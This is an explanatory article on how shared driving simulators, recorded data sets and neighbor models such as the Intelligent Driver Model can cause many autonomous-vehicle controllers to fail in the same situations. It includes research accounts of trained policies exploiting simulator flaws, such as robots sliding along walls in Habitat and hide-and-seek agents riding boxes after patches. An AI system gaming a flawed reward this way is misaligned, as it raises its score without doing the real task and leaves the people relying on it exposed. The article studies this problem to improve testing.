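# Shared Simulators and Common Neighbor Models as a Cause of Correlated Failures

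## How controllers are trained in simulation and what a shared error is

A controller is software that repeatedly observes a system and acts on it. Self-driving cars use controllers, as do the devices that connect solar farms to a power grid and the software agents that negotiate on a user's behalf. Developers train and test much of this software in simulators, programs that stand in for the real world, because a simulated crash does no real damage and thousands of trials can run at once. A simulator has to model the physics and also the other actors, such as the cars in the next lane, the machines on the same line, or the person at the other end of a conversation. The neighbor model is the part of the simulator that determines how these actors respond.

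Good simulators are expensive to build, so competing developers often use the same one, or parts of it. Reliance by many developers on one model, tool or data set is called monoculture, after the farming practice in which a single blight can destroy the whole crop. If a shared part is wrong, separately built products can fail in the same situations. Ordinary testing may not reveal this, since the tests may use the same faulty part.

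Driving is the easiest place to see how this could happen, because several of its simulators are public.

### One training cycle

A planner is a controller that chooses a vehicle's path. Researchers train or test many planners in nuPlan, a simulator and data set described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). It is based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (*CaRL*, 2025) trained a planner in nuPlan by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

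Each run begins when the program loads one of 269,075 recorded traffic scenarios, each 15 seconds long. The program places every car, cyclist and pedestrian in its recorded position and gives the planner control of one car. At each step, the planner receives an overhead picture of the scene and measurements such as the car's speed. Its neural network, which has about two million adjustable numbers, returns an acceleration and a steering command. A vehicle model moves the car accordingly, and the neighbors move too. This is called closed-loop simulation because the controller's actions change what happens next. The simulation is also reactive if the neighbors respond to those actions.

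A scoring rule then turns the step into a number:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - D$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covered during the step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault, such as speeding. $D$ is a deduction of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the run, so the planner loses any reward it could have received later. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added a constant bonus for every step survived.

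In the last stage, an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusts the planner's network after 512 copies of the simulator have each advanced 32 steps. It makes actions that earned more reward than expected more probable, and it limits the size of each adjustment. The copies then continue running until the next round. Training used 500 million steps, or about 30,000 rounds. No one specifies how the planner should merge or when it should yield, so its behavior in both cases depends on which actions raised the reward during training.

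Suppose now that the car has to merge from a ramp into a busy lane where the simulated drivers always brake for it. A planner that pushes into a narrow gap covers more of its route in 15 seconds than one that waits for a wide gap. Pushing in is never penalized, because the car behind always makes room. Each round of adjustment therefore makes pushing in more likely, even though some drivers on a real road do not make room.

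An experiment by Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, resembles the invented example of the merging car. They trained a planner among simulated cars that stop to avoid hitting it. The planner collided in 6.5% of test runs among cars of that kind, and in 25.15% when the other cars followed their recorded paths regardless of what it did. Part of the increase is an artifact, since a car on a recorded path will hit anything in its way. But a planner trained among cars on recorded paths collided in only 8.67% of runs on the same test, so most of the increase seems to come from the training. Fu and colleagues think the first planner had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions because the other cars stopped for it.

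### The parts that developers can share

The loop has several parts, and a developer can adopt one without the rest. Waymax lets users modify or replace each component, and nuPlan is modular too.

nuPlan models the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one and ignores tire slip, so it can't represent icy roads. It also gives the planner the exact position of every object. Other simulators, such as CARLA, render camera and laser-scanner signals, which takes much more computation.

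Recorded data can introduce errors by leaving situations out. Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded night driving and heavy rain because the software that labels the objects in each scene would have worked less well in those conditions. A planner trained only on their recordings therefore has no training in either. The scenario set, which is the fixed collection of situations in which a controller is trained or tested, can also have gaps, even when it is drawn from varied recordings.

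The scoring rule is an easily overlooked source of error. nuPlan's official score for closed-loop runs is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by penalties that can reduce it to zero, for instance after a collision. The score does not count stop-sign violations, so Jaeger and colleagues removed stop signs from the image their nuPlan planner receives, to save rendering time. This was sensible for the benchmark, but the planner could not obey stop signs because they were missing from its input.

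Two companies might write their own planners, record their own data and choose their own scoring rules, and still use the same neighbor model to simulate other drivers.

### How simulated neighbors behave

The simplest neighbor model is log replay, in which every other road user repeats what it did in the recorded drive. This is as realistic as possible while the planner drives as the human driver did, but it becomes unrealistic once the planner does something different, because the other road users don't react.

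Rule-based reactive neighbors follow a formula, so they can slow down for a car that was not in the recording. In nuPlan, only vehicles react this way. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behavior too hard to model.

Learned reactive neighbors are controlled by a network trained to continue recorded traffic. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) put one such network, SMART, into nuPlan, which lowered most planners' scores. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars strayed an average of 0.75 meters from the recorded paths, compared with 9.6 meters for the usual rule-based cars. Learned neighbors can also be wrong. To keep runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always selected the network's most probable movement, which tends to leave out what drivers do only occasionally.

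A developer can mix replay and rule-based traffic. Jaeger and colleagues chose between them at random, with equal odds, for each training run. Their planner therefore met some following cars that brake for a merging car and others that never do, but none that decides whether to brake the way a person would.

The standard rule for reactive cars is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which dates from 2000 and which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In its usual form it sets a car's acceleration as follows:

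$$\text{acceleration} = a \times (1 - \text{speed term} - \text{gap term})$$

$$\text{speed term} = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad \text{gap term} = (s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + v\,\Delta v/(2\sqrt{ab})$$

Three quantities change over time: the car's speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$, the car's speed minus that of the car ahead, which is positive when the gap is closing. The formula uses these to calculate a desired gap $s^*$. The speed term nears 1 as the car approaches its desired speed, and the gap term exceeds 1 when the actual gap is shorter than the desired one. The other symbols are settings, shown here with the values that *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) uses for an ordinary car.

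| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | gap kept at a standstill | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$ | 4 |

Take a car in the main lane at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with the next car 60 meters ahead at the same speed. The desired gap is 2 + 22.2 × 1.5 = 35.3 meters, and the formula gives a gentle acceleration of about 0.6 m/s². Another car is now alongside on the ramp with its indicator on. Nothing in the formula refers to it, so the acceleration stays at 0.6. Then that car moves over, also at 80 km/h, and leaves a gap of 10 meters:

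$$1.4\left[1-\left(\tfrac{80}{120}\right)^{4}-\left(\tfrac{35.33}{10}\right)^{2}\right] = 1.4\,[1-0.20-12.48] \approx -16.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

That exceeds the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues took as the physical limit of braking, and the IDM car reached that limit in their simulation of this maneuver. They considered the situation only mildly critical because the two cars travel at the same speed. With their revised formula, the car braked at no more than 2 m/s² and lost slightly less speed overall.

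So in the merging example, a car driven by IDM first ignores the merging car and then overreacts to it. IDM's main limitation is that it cannot represent a vehicle in an adjacent lane. It also leaves out the car's own sideways movement, explicit reaction time, and drivers who speed up to close a gap. Treiber and colleagues presented IDM as a single-lane model and restricted themselves to traffic in which lane changes do not matter. The trouble comes from using IDM to simulate the other driver in a negotiation over a gap, where, as Hagedorn and colleagues point out, a planner can exploit its passivity.

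### Mismodeling, blind spots and correlated failure

Every simulator differs from the world in many ways, most of them harmless. A difference is mismodeling if it changes which action is best. Giving trucks the wrong color is not mismodeling if the planner receives only positions and speeds, but simulating a driver who always brakes may be.

Even a small difference between simulated and real drivers can change which action is best. Suppose that a successful merge into a narrow gap has value $G$, a collision has value $-C$, waiting has value zero, and a fraction $q$ of drivers will not brake, which causes a collision. Merging is better than waiting only if $(1-q)G > qC$, that is, if $q < G/(G+C)$. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a merge is good, the threshold is 1%. In the simulator $q$ is zero, so merging is always better. On a road where 2% of drivers do not brake, waiting is better,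 so a controller trained with a neighbor model that matches the other 98% could still learn the wrong action.

A blind spot is a class of real situations that a controller handles badly because its training or tests left them out or misrepresented them. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives a stricter definition for one important case, where the simulator lacks some feature of the world and several real situations therefore look identical to the controller. A simulated situation is a blind spot if the controller's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the corresponding real situations. The paper's example is a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained there keeps going when an ambulance approaches because it can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, and further training in that simulator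 won't help. The merging car has a similar problem if its simulator represents drivers who will yield and drivers who won't as the same object.

Two or more controllers have correlated failures when they fail in the same situations more often than their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. For example, if two planners each fail in 1% of merges and their failures are independent, both will fail in one merge out of 10,000. If they instead fail whenever the other driver refuses to brake, and only then, both will fail in one merge out of 100. Each planner's own failure rate is 1% in both cases, so testing the planners separately does not show whether their failures are correlated.

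A shared error is mismodeling in a part of the simulator that several developers use. It is one possible cause of correlated failures, but two planners with nothing in common may also both fail in fog, so a correlation alone does not show that their developers shared a simulator. A shared error also may not produce joint failures, because one developer may have trained against other neighbor models as well or added a safety check that catches the bad merge.

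### Two forms of harm

In one form of harm, the same outside event causes many controllers to fail. For example, cars from five manufacturers might all be trained with simulated drivers who brake, then used in a city where drivers habitually close the gap. The cars could all fail there without ever coming near one another. This is worse than five unrelated faults because the failures happen together, and replacing one make of car with another doesn't help.

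The other form arises when the controllers meet. If one of these planners merges from a ramp while another drives in the main lane, they may collide. The first has learned that the car in the lane will brake, and the second has had little practice with cars cutting in, because the IDM neighbors it trained with stay in their lanes. An attentive human in either car might have prevented the crash. Something similar already happens in nuPlan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan uses IDM both as the neighbor model and as a simple planner to compare others with. When an IDM planner drives among IDM neighbors, neither side takes account of vehicles in adjacent lanes, and Hagedorn and colleagues saw collisions and abrupt maneuvers follow.

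Failures in response to outside events rise in proportion to the number of affected cars, but encounters between two affected cars rise roughly with the square of their share of traffic. If cars mix at random, such pairs make up one encounter in 10,000 when the share is 1%, and one in four when it is 50%. A trial of a few automated cars among human drivers can therefore reveal failures in response to outside events, but it will almost never produce failures between two affected cars.

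## Which simulators, data and neighbor models developers share

Separate developers can inherit the same error only if they use some of the same simulators, data or neighbor models. Academic researchers clearly do, and they name the tools in their papers. Companies disclose much less, but their publications suggest that operators of large robotaxi fleets build their own simulators, while many carmakers buy theirs.

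### Public simulators in research

In 2023 Fu and colleagues listed 18 public driving simulators besides their own Waymax, but two reviews from 2025 found that studies used CARLA most often. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, by Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, meaning rare and dangerous driving situations. CARLA appeared in 21 of them (19%), LGSVL, another open-source simulator, in 12 (11%), and SUMO and Simulink in five each, while 12 studies named no simulator. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* counted simulators in papers that use language models to create or run driving tests. CARLA appeared in 15 papers, LGSVL and Esmini in seven each, and SUMO in five, and commercial products hardly appeared.

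CARLA is therefore the most popular simulator, at least among people who study test scenarios, but it is not close to a monopoly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 peer-reviewed papers that train or test drivers in CARLA. Because the review was limited to CARLA papers, its total gives a sense of how many people use CARLA but not of CARLA's share of the field.

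Public competitions concentrate research more than these counts suggest. In the benchmark from *NAVSIM* (2024), a planner receives real camera and laser-scanner data once, commits to a path for the next four seconds and is scored on it. In the 2024 competition, 143 teams from 13 countries submitted 463 entries. Their methods ranged from vision-language models with billions of parameters to simple sampling of possible paths, but the benchmark tested every entry with the same kind of neighbors and the same scoring code. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (October 2026) still used NAVSIM for testing, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (November 2026) still used nuPlan.

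Neighbor models vary less than simulators do. NAVSIM first used log replay for the neighboring cars. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025) switched them to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in the second version to make the traffic more realistic.

| Simulator | Where its scenes come from | Neighbors it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | nuPlan recordings | IDM cars or log replay |
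| NAVSIM, version 1 | OpenScene, a reduced copy of nuPlan | log replay |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | OpenScene | IDM cars, replayed pedestrians |
| Waymax | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | log replay, or IDM cars that keep to their recorded paths |
| CARLA | artificial towns | rule-based reactive cars |

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) classes CARLA's traffic as IDM-based too. That may be too specific, because CARLA has its own traffic software, but its cars do follow hand-written rules. Waymax's arrangement is common. *GPUDrive* (2024) notes that many simulators based on recorded drives make a neighbor follow its recorded path and slow down when something gets in front of it.

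Developers can replace these defaults, as Peng and colleagues did when they swapped nuPlan's IDM cars for learned ones. But developers have a strong reason to keep them, because a score is comparable with published scores only if the neighbors were the same. Two research groups could choose different simulators, nuPlan and Waymax, and both end up testing against IDM.

### Common parts under different names

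Counting simulators understates the sharing, since simulators with different names can have the same contents.

Recorded drives are the clearest example of sharing. OpenScene, which supplies NAVSIM's scenes, is a version of nuPlan's data reduced to two frames per second, and it takes up about 2 terabytes instead of more than 20. A planner that does well on both nuPlan and NAVSIM has therefore done well on only one set of recordings, from four cities. NAVSIM would also lack night driving and heavy rain, as nuPlan does.

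Developers also share the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Waymax and GPUDrive both use it, and so does *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a contest for learned neighbor models with nearly 487,000 training scenarios. A laboratory that distrusts IDM and trains its own simulated drivers may well train them on the same recordings as its competitors. Sharing data seems milder than sharing a formula, because two networks can learn different behaviors from the same data, although neither can learn a behavior that the data leave out.

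Developers also reuse planner code. Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It uses IDM to produce several candidate paths, simulates each a few seconds ahead, scores them and follows the best one. In nuPlan's reactive mode, PDM-Closed and the cars around it therefore use the same car-following formula.

The first version of NAVSIM has no IDM neighbors, but its official scorer uses IDM indirectly by running PDM-Closed, a planner built on IDM. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that the scorer gets a reference path from PDM-Closed and uses it to normalize the tested planner's progress. PDM-Closed was also used to define Test14-hard, a nuPlan test set made up of scenarios where PDM-Closed performs poorly.

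Even a large collection of planners can be less varied than it looks. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both nuPlan and NAVSIM's second version to compare the two, and roughly a third were variants of IDM or PDM-Closed. But planners can be independent without scoring much lower. *Old-School Planners* covers sixteen textbook planners that choose paths by their own criteria, whereas PDM-Closed uses a copy of the benchmark's score. One of the sixteen scored 90.0 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed.

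Simulators that render camera images can also share a game engine. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine and describes its roads in the standard OpenDRIVE format, according to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *DISC* (2025) lists Deep Drive as another simulator built on Unreal and DReyeVR, a virtual-reality simulator, as an extension of CARLA. LGSVL runs on Unity instead. But Unity and the older version of Unreal that CARLA used for years both relied on NVIDIA's PhysX to calculate how solid objects move, so an error in PhysX could have reached users of both CARLA and LGSVL. It would have affected how cars skid or collide, but not whether a simulated driver yields.

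### Companies that build their own simulators

Some developers have built their own simulators and others have bought them since at least 2019. That year, Axios' *Playing God (virtually) with self-driving vehicles* reported that a Toyota research unit was the first customer for an NVIDIA simulation platform, while Waymo had driven 7 billion virtual miles with its own technology. *GarchingSim* (2024) notes that Waymo's simulator, Carcraft, and its rival Cruise's, The Matrix, were for internal use only.

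Waymo still builds its own simulation tools. Waymo (2026) describes its World Model, which generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes that engineers specify, including the behavior of other road users. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, June 2026) describes ReD, a virtual driver that Waymo compared to a crash dummy for behavior.

Waymo also has far more data for its neighbor models than it has shared with outsiders. *Symphony* (2022), a method for simulating other drivers, used 1.1 million private recordings of 30 seconds each and 64,500 public ones cut to 10 seconds. If the recordings don't overlap, the private set totals about 9,200 hours and the public set about 180. Findings about the neighbors in Waymax are therefore weak evidence about the neighbors that Waymo's own cars train with.

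Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities, unveiled a simulator called Apollo World on November 3, 2026. TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026) reported that it can generate up to 100,000 kilometers of driving a day, with cars and pedestrians that respond to the robotaxi. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026), Wang Liang of Baidu says they were made to respond because the recorded traffic in log replay does not react to what the robotaxi does.

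Baidu tests its driving model on roads as well as in simulation. Its engineers told Gasgoo that each new version drives more than 700,000 kilometers with a safety operator before it carries passengers. That much testing should expose a simulator error that matters every few thousand kilometers, but it would probably miss one that matters only once in several million.

An in-house simulator can still contain parts from elsewhere. The Chinese carmaker XPeng trains its simulator on its own recordings and uses it to train and test driving software. But *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that XPeng's engineers started from Wan2.2, a publicly available video-generating model, and left the components that compress video and interpret text unchanged. Any other company that starts from Wan2.2 gets the same components. XPeng specifies the movements of other cars separately, so a flaw inherited from Wan2.2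 would more likely distort the simulated camera images than how neighboring cars drive.

Waymo's World Model is also built on another developer's model, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes of all kinds. Waymo says that most of the industry's simulation models are instead trained from scratch on only the road data each company collects, but it gave no figures and was promoting its own approach. If it's right, most companies' simulators should differ in their errors because each learned from different roads, and the move to general-purpose models could make their errors more alike.

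### Simulators for sale and open platforms

Applied Intuition, a California company that sells simulation software to vehicle makers, makes the boldest claim about market share. Its *18 of the top 20 automakers trust our solutions* names Volkswagen Group, Woven Planet (a Toyota subsidiary), May Mobility and the truck developer Kodiak as customers. The company's home page also carries endorsements from Isuzu and NI, a test equipment maker that combines its own systems with Applied Intuition's simulator. NI's customers could therefore be using the simulator under another company's name.

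The figure of 18 is the vendor's own, and it covers "solutions" in general. *Applied Intuition at $830M/year up 2x YoY* (2026), a report by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes about a third of the company's revenue to simulation and testing. Some of the 18 may have bought something else, or may use the simulator for parking aids rather than for planners that merge into traffic. Customers can also use their own recordings, as Kodiak does when it reruns its own drives, which is part of its use of the software. The figure makes it likely that many carmakers share a supplier, but it doesn't establish that their planners learned from the same simulated drivers.

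In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo, a free set of tools that includes a driving model, a simulator called AlpaSim and more than 1,700 hours of recordings, which is more than nuPlan has. The announcement named Lucid, Uber and JLR, the maker of Jaguar and Land Rover cars. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, these companies were "showing interest", which does not mean they were using it.

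By August NVIDIA had added AlpaGym to the package. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes it as a program that trains a driving model by trial and error inside AlpaSim. A small company could now get its initial model, training environment and much of its data from one supplier. If several companies did so, they would share almost every layer.

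Purchased simulators may also come to contain NVIDIA's models. Sacra reports that Applied Intuition partnered with NVIDIA in March 2026 to use Cosmos, a family of models that simulate physical scenes. Introl's *NVIDIA Physical AI at NeurIPS*, a vendor's blog post, names four makers of humanoid robots that build on Cosmos: Figure AI, 1X, Agility Robotics and X-Humanoid. It also lists a Cosmos model as the basis of an early Alpamayo driving model. If both accounts are right, a carmaker could adapt a planner based on one Cosmos model and test it in a simulator that contains another, even though the planner and simulator came from different companies. Both accounts are secondhand, so they are better treated as leads than as evidence of how much sharing there is.

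Robot developers also have proprietary options. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a simulation engine that reconstructs a real task, such as packing a box, and generates thousands of variations on it. World Labs acquired the engine in July when it took over SceniX. Its robots learned some tasks without any real-world training data. For those tasks, nothing during training can correct an error in the simulator, and only later tests on physical robots, which World Labs does carry out, can reveal it.

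### How widely each layer is shared

The ranking below starts with the most widely shared layer. It is based mainly on how many separately named tools contain each part, because hardly anyone publishes user numbers.

| Rank | Layer | Sharing in research | Sharing among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbor formula | IDM comes with nuPlan, Waymax and NAVSIM version 2, and is part of PDM-Closed | no public figures |
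| 2 | Recorded drives | nuPlan's and Waymo's recordings each serve several simulators or contests | Waymo and XPeng use their own; no count of NVIDIA's users |
| 3 | Game engine and physics | Unreal in CARLA and Deep Drive, Unity in LGSVL | no public figures |
| 4 | Complete simulator | CARLA in 19% of 110 corner-case studies | Applied Intuition claims 18 of the top 20 automakers, across all its products |
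| 5 | Planner code | PDM-Closed in NAVSIM's scorer and in many comparisons | no public figures |
| 6 | General video or world model | no usage count | Genie 3 at Waymo, Wan2.2 at XPeng; Cosmos at Applied Intuition, according to Sacra |

The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows could easily change places. Unreal certainly belongs above CARLA, because it is part of CARLA and so at least as widespread. A ranking for companies alone might put the complete simulator first, if Applied Intuition's customers mostly use its simulator. The general models are last because the three known cases in driving involve three different models, but this layer is also changing fastest.

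Interviews with engineers have not filled the gaps. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described a sequence of tests from pure simulation to real vehicles, and one complained that developers rarely share comparable results or evaluation procedures. The researchers asked about tools but did not count which products the companies use. A count would not have revealed much about the industry, because there were only nine participants and seven were recruited through existing contacts.

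The most important gap in the public data is whether commercial developers more often keep a simulator vendor's default neighbor model or fit their own. Two carmakers with the same simulator could train against quite different simulated drivers if each fitted them to its own recordings. If both kept the default, they would also share its assumptions about when other drivers brake.

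## How training turns a simulator's error into the same error in many controllers

Suppose two carmakers keep the same default neighbor model. The model's errors reach both planners through selection. Training searches for the policy (the rule by which a learned controller chooses its actions) that scores highest in the simulator. A policy can score highly because it drives well or because errors in the simulator inflate its score, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

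### Why the winning policy tends to be overrated

Write the simulated value of a policy $\pi$ as its true value plus an error:

$$\hat V(\pi) = V(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

The error depends on the policy because different policies lead to different situations. If a car never merges, the way simulated drivers respond to merging doesn't affect its score.

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true value and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest simulated value, which the developer keeps. By definition $\hat V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi^*)$. Writing out both sides and rearranging gives:

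$$e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

The middle term is the true value that the developer loses by keeping $\hat\pi$. The simulator must have overrated $\hat\pi$, relative to the best policy, by at least that much. An error that raises or lowers every policy's score by the same amount cancels out. If the simulator underrates a good policy, the developer rejects it without testing it on a road, so the error isn't discovered.

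Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Good models reduce this bias but don't remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that the overstatement can be large even when the models are accurate and well calibrated. Of the 55 papers it collected from a management journal, all but two had estimated a policy's benefit in a way that is open to this bias.

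In robotics the term is simulation optimization bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a simulator with uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients. They draw $n$ sets of parameters at random and train a policy to do well on average across them. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected reward of a policy with settings $\theta$ in a world with parameters $\xi$, and let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be its average over the $n$ draws. The bias is:

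$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The left term is the score a developer can expect to see at the end of training, and the right term is the best that any policy can achieve across all the possible worlds. The difference can't be negative because the highest score in every draw is at least the score of any given policy $\theta$. The average highest score is therefore at least the average score of every $\theta$, including the best one. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. So each policy's score can be right on average while the winning score is still too high on average.

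Muratore and colleagues also tried this on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in that version, but on the real devices they failed all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole. Most policies trained across many versions worked on the real devices.

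### Ten developers and one gap in traffic

In a toy example, waiting for a wide gap is worth 70 points and squeezing into a narrow one is worth 60. The simulator's estimate for waiting is correct, but its estimate for squeezing is off by 20 points and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the estimate is too high, at 80, the developer picks squeezing and loses 10 points of true value. If it is too low, at 40, the developer correctly picks waiting and loses nothing. The average loss is 5 points.

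The simulator's estimate of squeezing is right on average, since 80 and 40 average to 60, but the winning score is too high on average. It is either 80 or 70, which averages to 75, while no policy is worth more than 70. This difference of 5 is the simulation optimization bias.

Now let ten developers do this, either with one simulator among them or with ten simulators whose errors are independent.

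| | One shared error | Ten independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per developer | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that all ten choose wrongly | 1/2 | 1/1024 |
| Chance that none does | 1/2 | 1/1024 |
| Chance that three to seven do | 0 | 912/1024, or 89% |

No developer does worse on average by sharing a simulator, which is one reason the risk is easy to miss from inside a single company. With independent errors, some cars will nearly always squeeze while others wait, but with a shared error, either all the cars choose wrongly or none do. If the ten developers were split evenly between just two simulators, the chance that all ten choose wrongly would fall to 1/4.

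Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because separate teams can make the same mistake when something is hard to model. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives friction as an example. Simulations often underestimate it, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get a robot moving. Ten teams that each wrote their own friction model could all underestimate friction, so the true figure for separately built simulators probably lies between the two columns.

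### Missing behavior, wrong responses and features that the world lacks

The toy example treats every error as a number added to a score. In practice, what a policy learns from a flawed simulator depends on what is wrong with it.

A simulator may leave out a behavior altogether, and a policy can't learn from an event that never happens in training. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained versions of a neural network simulator to predict how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D moves, using 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never falls. When Singh then trained walking policies inside these simulators, at most 0.2% of the simulated runs ended in a fall. In a conventional physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 runs. The lack of recorded falls was probably not the only cause, since the recording also covered few of the speeds and turns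 that the policies had to practice. Singh had no physical robot, so both results come from simulations.

In log replay, the surrounding traffic never responds to the planner. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner that was deliberately trained this way because its reward measured how closely it followed the recorded human driver, whose path would be a poor guide if the traffic changed. But a planner trained this way never meets a driver who yields to it or speeds up to keep it out. *DRARL* (2025), which studies learning from cases where a human had to take over from the software, warns that such a policy can overfit to one particular set of recorded movements and become more dangerous.

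If a simulator can't produce a certain kind of crash, training pushes two planners trained in it to drop the safety margins that would prevent that crash, because leaving extra room slows them down and the crash never happens in training. The planners may still react differently to a situation the simulator leaves out, because training hasn't shaped either reaction. If the simulator has no ambulances, for example, one planner may brake for a real one by luck.

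A wrong response from a simulated person is more likely to produce the same mistake in many controllers, because it rewards a particular action. In the squeezing example, the simulated driver always brakes, so training rewards the controller for pushing in. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) notes that simulators usually give people fixed movement patterns and a few basic reactions, which a policy could exploit.

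In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how much a planner can come to depend on the neighbors it trained with. They trained a planner by self-play, where one network drives every car in the scene, so each car's neighbors are copies of itself. The finished planner caused almost no collisions among its copies, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars. That higher rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training, so more practice with the same neighbors did not fix the problem. IDM cars are not real drivers, and the result doesn't predict a crash rate on roads, but it does show that a planner that rarely collides among its training neighbors can do much worse among others.

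Finally, a simulator may contain something the real world lacks. In Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that trained robots had learned to cut corners by sliding, sometimes along paths shorter than any a real robot could follow. They tested nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a scanned copy of it. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order for path efficiency in the real laboratory than in simulation. After they tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

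Fixing one such flaw can lead training to exploit another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. After the researchers patched one exploit, the agents found others, and the seekers eventually learned to ride on top of boxes to get past the hiders' walls. The inequality above explains why, because once a patch removes the most overrated policy, training may select the next most overrated one.

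### Why different algorithms can agree on a mistake

A policy's score in a simulator does not depend on the algorithm that found the policy. If squeezing scores 80 and waiting scores 70, any algorithm good enough to compare them will produce a policy that squeezes. Two companies that use the same simulator can therefore write their own training code and still train controllers that make the same wrong maneuver.

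Sliding along walls in Habitat offers a partial test. It is on by default, and although most researchers agree that it should be off, some published code still uses it. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained robots to find the place shown in a photograph. They built the vision network in several ways, then trained and tested each design once with sliding and once without.

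| How the network compares the photograph with the camera image | Success with sliding | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks them, convolutional network | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Stacks them, convolutional network with rearranged pixels | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Stacks them, vision transformer | 71.1% | 35.3% |
| Processes them separately (three designs) | 12.5–13.8% | 6.9–13.2% |
| Links them patch by patch, after pre-training on another task | 90.5% | 81.7% |

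The three designs that stack the images navigated well with sliding, but each lost about half of its success or more without it. The designs that process the images separately could barely navigate with or without sliding, so a policy evidently needs some competence before it can exploit a flaw in the simulator. Among the designs that navigated well, the pre-trained network lost the least, perhaps because it had learned to compare images before it was trained in the simulator.

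Part of the drop occurs because the task is harder without sliding, since a robot that hits a wall often gets stuck. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether the different robots got stuck in the same places. All of the robots also used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) moved policies from several algorithms between physics engines. How well a policy transferred depended on the environment and the task, not on the algorithm.

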